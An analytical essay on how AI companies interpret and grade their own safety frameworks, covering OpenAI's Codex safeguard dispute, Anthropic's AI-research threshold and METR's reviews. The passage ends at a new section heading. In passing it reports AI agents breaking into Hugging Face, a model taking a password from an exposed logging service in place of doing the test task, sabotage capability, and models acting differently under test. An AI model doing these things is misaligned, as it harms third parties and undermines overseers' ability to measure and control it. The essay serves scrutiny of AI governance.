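In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He may be right, but the negotiators in the experiment would presumably also have called their predictions reasonable.

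In later work on the same lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found that telling people about the bias did little to reduce it, because they expected to find it in their opponents rather than in themselves. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. A developer could easily copy this by having whoever proposes a reading of the framework also write the best argument against it.

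### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it had to interpret a clause in its own rules that had never applied before. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model passed the preset thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

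The Preparedness Framework then in force dated from April 2025. In a table, OpenAI listed each threshold's capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards the company must have. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI required "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", but only for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to protect the company from a model that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work while thousands of copies run on their computers.

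In the neighbouring column, on risk, OpenAI explains why a model skilled at hacking might be dangerous inside the company. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", such a model could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

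OpenAI did not have misalignment safeguards of the required standard. It had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". Later in the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that Codex did, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

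The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said that Codex had completed the full testing and governance process. The spokesperson added that Codex had shown no long-range autonomy on substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

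Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI seemed to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that Codex lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own. According to Gallagher's article, which is the Midas Project's own account, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the wording clear.

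The critics have the better case on the wording. OpenAI mentioned long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not in its list of what the company must do. It restricted this safeguard to large-scale internal deployment, so it could have added a condition about autonomy too. The entry for High biology contains nothing like this requirement, which suggests it was not boilerplate.

OpenAI's reading has some support, though. A safeguard presumably exists to address the risk listed beside it, and that risk depends on long-range autonomy. In a separate entry for long-range autonomy, the framework also suggests requiring a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. If that applied to every High model, OpenAI would already have owed such reports for the models it had rated High in biology. The requirement makes more sense if it covers only High models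 that also have long-range autonomy. Still, a reader has to study two tables to reach this view, and the safeguards column at first glance suggests the opposite.

Under its interpretation, OpenAI also needed to know whether Codex had long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for this. The evidence it published was mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, the outside security firm. But OpenAI took its own network tests as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model was unusually good at sabotage when told to attempt it, but seldom acted deceptively.

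OpenAI treated these two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but when it couldn't measure long-range autonomy, it assumed that the model lacked it. Uncertainty about the model is a poor reason to do without a safeguard, even though long-range autonomy was only a "research category" that OpenAI was still learning to assess.

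If OpenAI had been an agency, it would have struggled to meet the conditions in *Kisor*. Its reading was official and drew on its expertise. But it is doubtful that the clause was genuinely ambiguous, and the company announced its interpretation in the same document as the launch, almost ten months after adopting the text. None of this shows bad faith, and the people who wrote the clause may well have intended the reading given in the note. But only OpenAI knows what it meant, and it identified the ambiguity the first time the clause would have worked against its interests.

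### What happened afterwards

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation since. As Gallagher observes, no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model is released.

The argument revived in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, recalled that OpenAI had excused itself in February by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July attack had reportedly operated on their own for days, so he asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that OpenAI did not respond to specific questions about whether the models had met its Critical standard. A spokesperson said the company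 was conducting a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Because OpenAI was testing newer and more capable models in July, the attack doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right about Codex, but it does make the February reading look like a short-lived advantage. By August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The February safeguards might have needed less, but the figure gives some idea of how much computing power a company can save by deciding that such a clause doesn't apply yet.

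In November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the July attack under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI had said in its August account that before the attack it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

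### How developers word their frameworks now

OpenAI now designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three months after the Codex launch, as its framework under SB 53. The description of High cyber capability, now called Tier 2, is almost the same as before, but OpenAI no longer lists required safeguards beside it. The company promises "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model, and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Nobody could repeat the Midas Project's accusation under this text, because it contains no specific safeguard to quote. The older Preparedness Framework still has its table, and in August OpenAI was still promising to revise it.

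Anthropic also keeps two documents. Gallagher complains that it wrote a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 instead of submitting its more detailed policy. Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that differs from the statutory definitions, so it addresses legal requirements elsewhere. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but not for the legal one to contain fewer promises. A simpler explanation, which would also apply to OpenAI, is that a precise promise carries more legal risk once a state can enforce it.

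Both OpenAI frameworks rely on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the Codex system card, OpenAI said that a model had to excel on all three cyber tests to be rated High, but that doing so was not sufficient. This is reasonable, since each test had serious gaps. It also means that an outsider can never show from the scores alone that OpenAI should have rated a model High. In the newer framework, OpenAI softens this by noting that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, though it does not promise to keep doing so.

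The wording of the thresholds is also open to interpretation. After the Hugging Face attack, several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have met the Critical standard for cybersecurity. Johnston agreed, but acknowledged that OpenAI could argue otherwise because the standard refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which might require the model to break into the core of an operating system.

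OpenAI labels some of its newer tiers "exploratory", including most of those for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. It calls its whole approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and gives no levels for it. The label is honest, and a company that left these risks out until it understood them would deserve more criticism. But the label means that a tier may change substantially, perhaps at about the time a model reaches it. Tests may also fail to show when a model has reached a tier. One criterion for the highest loss-of-control tier is that monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether the model is evading control.

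Anthropic instead relies on the distinction between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Some of the plans are fairly specific. For models that could help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. It also defines one threshold for automated research partly as a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

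The recommendations do not bind Anthropic, and the goals in its separate Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments" either. This is more candid than using an adjective to hide an exemption, because readers can see which promises the company has declined to make. But the effect on compliance is similar, since Anthropic can fall short of a recommendation without breaking a rule.

### Exact rules and how companies get round them

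Even an exact rule can leave a developer room to decide which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, adopted one of the most exact rules in any framework, which barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%. xAI justified this by saying that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for programming.

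Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had conducted further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. The Midas Project suspects that the upgrade was really a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Even on Google's account, it is hard to see why such a large rise in score would not count as a material increase in performance.

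*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) made a more systematic comparison. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

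The totals are low partly because of the standard used to score them. Aircraft makers can use decades of accident data to set a tolerable failure rate, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions, and they measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company could reach 52% by adopting, for each criterion, the best practice already in another company's framework, so immature science can't be the reason for omitting a clause that a competitor has already written.

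### When loose wording is the right choice

Developers nevertheless have a strong reason to word their rules flexibly. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will work. OpenAI's cyber tests support this argument. The company rebuilt one set of challenges in July 2025 because some had become too easy or tested nothing important, and it added new network scenarios in August, in November and again for Codex. If its April 2025 framework had fixed a score on the tests used that month, OpenAI would soon have been bound to a score that meant very little.

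A test score can mislead. In one scenario, Codex was supposed to find a flaw in an encryption system, but it instead got the password from a logging service that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake. A rule that counted every success would have credited Codex with a skill it hadn't shown, although it had shown a different one that an attacker would also find useful. To see the difference, someone had to look at how Codex got the password.

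The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that it is worth working out the details of a law in advance when the same situation will come up often. When the situation will be rare, it takes less effort to adopt a broad standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", and let someone fill in the details when a case arises. Models that reach a new threshold are rare and differ greatly, which favours broad standards. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has similarly defended the absence of detailed requirements in SB 53, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to prescribe good ones.

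But a judge or jury, not the driver, decides whether the driver met the standard of reasonable care. The same broad wording is much riskier when the party that benefits from a lenient reading also interprets the rule. Anthropic admits part of this, noting that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's and concluding that outside parties would ideally decide which safety arguments are good enough.

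Until then, a developer could leave the tests unspecified and still commit to what it will do if they are inconclusive. For example, it could promise to keep a safeguard whenever it can't tell whether a condition for waiving it has been met. The developer could make this promise without predicting which tests will matter in two years, and it would have settled the Codex case without any argument over columns.

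### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

Contract law has an old rule, *contra proferentem* ("against the one who puts it forward"), for text with two reasonable meanings. If one party wrote the contract, a court may choose the meaning that favours the other. Under California's civil code, courts should interpret any remaining uncertainty "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". The rule matters most for insurance policies and other standard forms, which customers must accept as written. Without it, drafters would profit from ambiguity they could have prevented.

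In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court described this rule as a last resort for cases in which a court can't work out what the parties intended. OpenAI might reply that its intention is known because it published a note explaining it. That reply is weakened by how courts usually read contracts. They look at what the words would have conveyed to a reasonable reader at the time, so a drafter can't settle a dispute by revealing afterwards what it privately had in mind.

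If the rule applied to the Codex dispute, OpenAI would lose. At best for the company, the framework has two reasonable readings, and under the one unfavorable to OpenAI, a High cyber rating was enough to require the misalignment safeguards.

It is less obvious whether the rule should apply, because a safety framework is not a contract with the public. SB 53 also carries fines, and courts are generally reluctant to punish people who may not have known what an unclear provision required. That concern has little force when the defendant wrote the provision, because a developer unsure of its meaning can ask the people who drafted it or rewrite it before acting.

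A more practical worry is that developers would respond by promising less. If every ambiguity counts against the author, a developer is safest with a framework that makes hardly any specific commitments, and OpenAI's newer document suggests what that might look like. A strict rule of interpretation would therefore work well only if someone other than the developer decided the minimum that a framework must contain.

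A developer could also adopt the rule voluntarily by announcing that it will follow the stricter of two plausible readings until it amends the text. For OpenAI in February, this would have been less drastic than the dispute suggests. The disputed safeguard concerned large-scale use inside the company, so the clause would have limited how widely OpenAI's own staff could use the model until the company built the safeguards or rewrote the clause. It would not in itself have stopped OpenAI from selling Codex to customers.

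## Measuring and reporting one's own compliance

After a developer decides what its rule means, it must still determine whether a particular model crosses the rule's threshold. Crossing the threshold triggers stricter duties but doesn't itself breach the rule, so a developer that wrongly concludes its model is below the threshold can omit protections it promised and still have no recorded violations.

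To assess its own compliance, a developer chooses a test, tries to elicit the model's full capabilities, judges the results and publishes a conclusion. The company's interests can influence any of these steps even if nobody lies.

### From the test to the published verdict

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a user past a model's safeguards. By January 2027 it wanted to find them in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic also chose the test, which was its own report on whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6. Matching hundreds of outsiders is a demanding target, and nothing suggests that the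 comparison was unfair. But "substantial" could refer to the number of jailbreaks, their severity or their originality, and Anthropic could choose among these after seeing the results.

Evaluators call the next step elicitation. A model's score depends heavily on the prompts and tools its testers give it, and on whether they train it a little further for the task. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated that most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Testers can always try one more technique, so somebody has to decide when to stop, and it is convenient to stop when the score is low and a launch is near. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation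 of its misalignment assessment that models may do this more often than the company believes.

People tend to examine unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. For *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had invented. The test strip was plain paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that a change would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. The first group, for whom an unchanged strip was bad news, watched it for longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

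OpenAI's staff were right to investigate how GPT-5.3-Codex got a password from an exposed logging service. But a low score can also be wrong, for instance because a tool crashed or the testers wrote a poor prompt. A team that investigates every suspicious success but accepts every failure will underestimate its models, even if each correction it makes is justified.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The sample was also small, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion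 on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what evaluators had learned about Opus 4.6 since its release.

A company that grades itself can also be unaware of the most important fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in protection that Anthropic disclosed in August, when it also downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists. Anthropic missed a serious lapse for months when reviewing itself, but it then published an embarrassing correction, which is more than a company would do if it wanted only to look good.

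### How Anthropic defines a doubling

The best-documented self-assessment is Anthropic's, against its threshold for automated AI research, because METR saw much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic worries that as its models do more of the work of building their successors, people may lose the ability to understand and control the process.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways Anthropic can reach the threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings the progress that would take two at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest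 extended progress it has seen under those conditions. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than, say, more staff or computing power. The trend must also look likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) on April 2, and version 3.4 on July 8. The August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes since February. In the February report, Anthropic's argument concerned models that could automate research entirely, and METR objected that AI might speed up research a great deal before it got that far. The current definition covers this case, which makes the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic then had to judge its models as they stood on July 15, a week after version 3.4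 took effect.

In the policy, Anthropic distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling the productivity of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the first is much harder. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic and has not seen the unredacted report. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its software, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

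Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in software, which is a factor of four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that labour would need to have increased about tenfold by now. On the same assumptions, and ignoring the exhaustion of easy ideas, researchers who worked four times as fast would raise the overall pace by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7.

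Anthropic could therefore honestly publish very different figures for the same speed-up. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic had earlier estimated that the benefit of its Mythos model to employees was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* found that very unlikely if it meant the model was worth as much as having every employee fit four hours of work into one. None of these figures can settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the threshold concerns the pace of progress itself.

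### The August verdict

In its public report of August 14, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, but by "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that other factors had caused the faster progress of 2025, but thought its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. It rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* finds the company less confident on this subject than before, because models now scored too well on its best tests of research tasks for the tests to tell them apart.

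Anthropic had also written a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR disclosed about it. The central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

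METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic lean towards thinking the models had not.

The public verdict was probably correct, and the sentence about a factor of two was true of the central estimate. But a careful reader of the private version would have thought the company might already have passed the threshold, while the public version suggested it still had some way to go. Whoever edited the text may have thought they were only simplifying it or protecting commercial secrets, but the edit happened to favour Anthropic.

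Whether a threshold counts as crossed also depends on the developer's default when it is uncertain. OpenAI has treated models as over a cyber threshold when it could not rule that out. If Anthropic had done the same with its own threshold in August, it would have had to declare the threshold crossed, given the private sentence about plausibility.

### METR's own estimate

On the same day as its review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report of a separate investigation that ran into October. The report draws on internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

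METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The estimate varies a good deal with the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes how far it falls when other companies' models are included.

| What the figure describes | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress after October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times the earlier pace (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Brinsa |
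| The same, with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Brinsa |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team | Brinsa |
| How much faster staff felt they worked, from informal polls | About 12 times | Brinsa |

METR thought that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. An analyst who hoped to stay below two could have chosen one of them and defended it honestly. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not reflect this choice of assumptions, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

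The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could explain the data as a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Including the recent internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Anthropic had such models in August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that appeared more powerful than the best Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. Outsiders who follow product launches would see slower progress than Anthropic's staff do.

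METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

That 80% leaves room for another dispute over wording, and Anthropic's officers decide such disputes. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI alone would have multiplied it by about 1.7. A strict reader could say that Anthropic had not yet doubled the pace it would expect without AI. A reader who stressed the attribution clause could answer that automation need only account for a "substantial part" of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial.

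### Cotra's reading and the statement to investors

Cotra published her essay the day after METR's reports. In her reading of the investigation and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the policy's line, because progress was about twice as fast and AI was probably the main reason it stayed that way.

Cotra's reading is reasonable but does not follow from METR's figures alone. METR measured Anthropic against its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. On the other hand, AI tools presumably helped a little even in that earlier period, so the pace without them would have been slower. METR's finding also concerns tasks with clear answers, while the threshold concerns capabilities in general. Cotra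 was judging the position in October, so both she and the August verdict could be right.

The argument soon became partly moot. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its draft prospectus had to describe the risks of the business. Zinner compared three versions. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it admitted that this had happened before and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, four days after Cotra's essay, Anthropic wrote that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It did not base the finding on what it had observed in current models, and it removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as over the threshold.

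One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the whole research programme. But a customer who read the system card and an investor who read the prospectus would have formed different impressions of the company's position. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

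Anthropic had a good reason to base its decision on a forecast. Benchmark trends reflect how fast research was moving some time ago, so a company that waits for them will always act late. But outsiders can't check an unpublished forecast, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when.

It is also unclear which answer would have served Anthropic's interests. Declaring a crossing commits the company to more safety work and draws attention to an alarming trend, but investors may see research that moves twice as fast as a reason to buy. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. An issuer can also be sued for leaving a material fact out of a prospectus,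 which may explain the timing better than any hope of impressing the market.

Brinsa identifies the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has day-to-day authority over the policy's meaning, as Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders. McCandlish may well have been the best-informed judge available, but he wasn't disinterested. After the offering, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. McCandlish responded to METR's findings by writing that many of them matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

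Anthropic's plan for the threshold includes security research, systematic tests of alignment, and recording critical development work so that AI can search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also includes being able to find more jailbreaks than the bug bounty's participants, which Anthropic had said a month earlier it could do. On November 30 the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, which is also the concern behind the threshold. However, he can end the pause when he chooses.

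### The verdict OpenAI gave against itself

Developers that grade themselves sometimes report unfavorable results. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused some of its training and released the model only after confirming the rating and adding safeguards.

The way OpenAI reached this verdict is more impressive than the announcement. Astra had used a flaw it remembered in one ExploitBench task, so OpenAI's staff could have marked the test as contaminated and stopped there. The students with the paper strips retested in the hope of better news, but OpenAI's retest used flaws too recent for Astra to remember, which removed the company's best argument for a lower rating.

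However, circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to be candid. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, and outside experts were already saying that the models responsible seemed to have reached Critical, so a confident denial in August would have been hard to defend. The rating also did not keep Astra off the market. OpenAI's framework lets the company sell a Critical model once it judges its safeguards sufficient. The decisive self-assessment was therefore of the safeguards rather than the model's abilities, and OpenAI judged them sufficient.

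Still, OpenAI lost several weeks of work on its largest run because of the pause, which is evidence that companies can reach conclusions about themselves that set back their own work.

### Auditors in Gujarat and banks in Germany

Disputes over a single model rarely show whether self-grading is biased, because nobody knows the correct grade. Researchers in two older fields have compared many self-interested reports with independent measurements or later events.

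In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and left about half of them under this system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

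Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, a form of air pollution, but the technicians' measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they visited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

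The researchers changed several things at once, so the main comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. Many of the Gujarat auditors must also have been inventing readings, which is much worse than anything METR found at Anthropic. The 1.97 also falls just below a limit, but a single figure can land there by chance, whereas in Gujarat the pattern appeared across hundreds of readings. The experiment is most useful as evidence that the same kind of test can produce very different reports when the testers' pay and prospects no longer depend on the firm they are testing. An AI developer's own evaluators depend on their employer more than a hired auditor depends on a client.

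Banks are a closer parallel because they build their own risk models and use them to determine how much capital they need. Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could estimate each borrower's chance of default and use this to calculate the capital it had to hold against losses. Lower estimates meant less capital and usually more profit. Supervisors had to approve the models before banks could use them.

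Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied this change in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using data on individual loans. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the old, fixed requirements. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the study, they calculated that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than the others, but banks had to hold less capital against them.

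The banks had also charged higher interest on those riskier loans, so their lending staff apparently priced in a danger that the official estimates left out. Supervisors could have learned from comparing the risks a bank reported with the rates it charged when its own money was at stake. For an AI developer, the closest equivalents to those rates are its internal forecasts, its research budgets and what it tells investors. Anthropic's private report and its prospectus both put the company nearer to the threshold than its public report did.

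Bank supervisors could eventually detect a bad model of credit risk because borrowers default often. AI evaluators lack this check because catastrophes caused by AI models would be rare. A developer could underestimate the risk for years without any event exposing the mistake.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

A pass is evidence of compliance only if a firm that broke its rules would be less likely to get one than a firm that followed them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a pass should raise the probability that a firm complied. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

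Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a firm complied with its framework. Firms that complied give themselves a pass 99% of the time. Firms that broke their rules also pass themselves 80% of the time, because they read a clause generously or stopped testing too soon. Out of 1,000 such firms, 700 complied and 693 of those pass. The other 300 did not comply, and 240 of them pass as well. That makes 933 passes, of which 693 are deserved, so

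P(complied | pass) = (0.70 × 0.99) / (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.74.

The observer's estimate rises from 70% to about 74%. If a reviewer grades instead and wrongly passes only 20% of the breaches, 60 undeserved passes remain and the estimate rises to about 92%, even though the compliant firms behaved the same way in both cases.

The result depends heavily on the 80%, which nobody has measured for AI developers. Someone who trusts the companies more might put it at 40%, and a pass would then raise the probability to about 85%. The German banks underreported even though supervisors had approved their models, which is a reason not to go much lower on trust alone.

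A fail is far more informative. With the original numbers, 60 of the 300 firms that broke their rules fail themselves, and so do 7 of the 700 that complied. An observer who sees a firm fail itself should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a breach from 30% to about 90%. The same reasoning applies to whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is why OpenAI's verdict on Astra was more credible than a clean result would have been.

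That calculation assumes that firms rarely declare that they have crossed the threshold when they have not. If such a declaration also attracts investors, some firms may make it too early. Suppose 10% of the firms below the threshold did so. There would then be 70 false declarations for every 60 true ones, so a given declaration would have only about a 46% chance of being true.

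## Changing a rule that one is bound by

A developer that can neither pass its own test nor interpret the rule in its own favour can still change the rule. It often should, since a company that never revised its framework would keep following mistaken rules. But if a developer can revise its own rules, there is an old doubt about whether they bind it at all.

### The sovereign who can repeal the law

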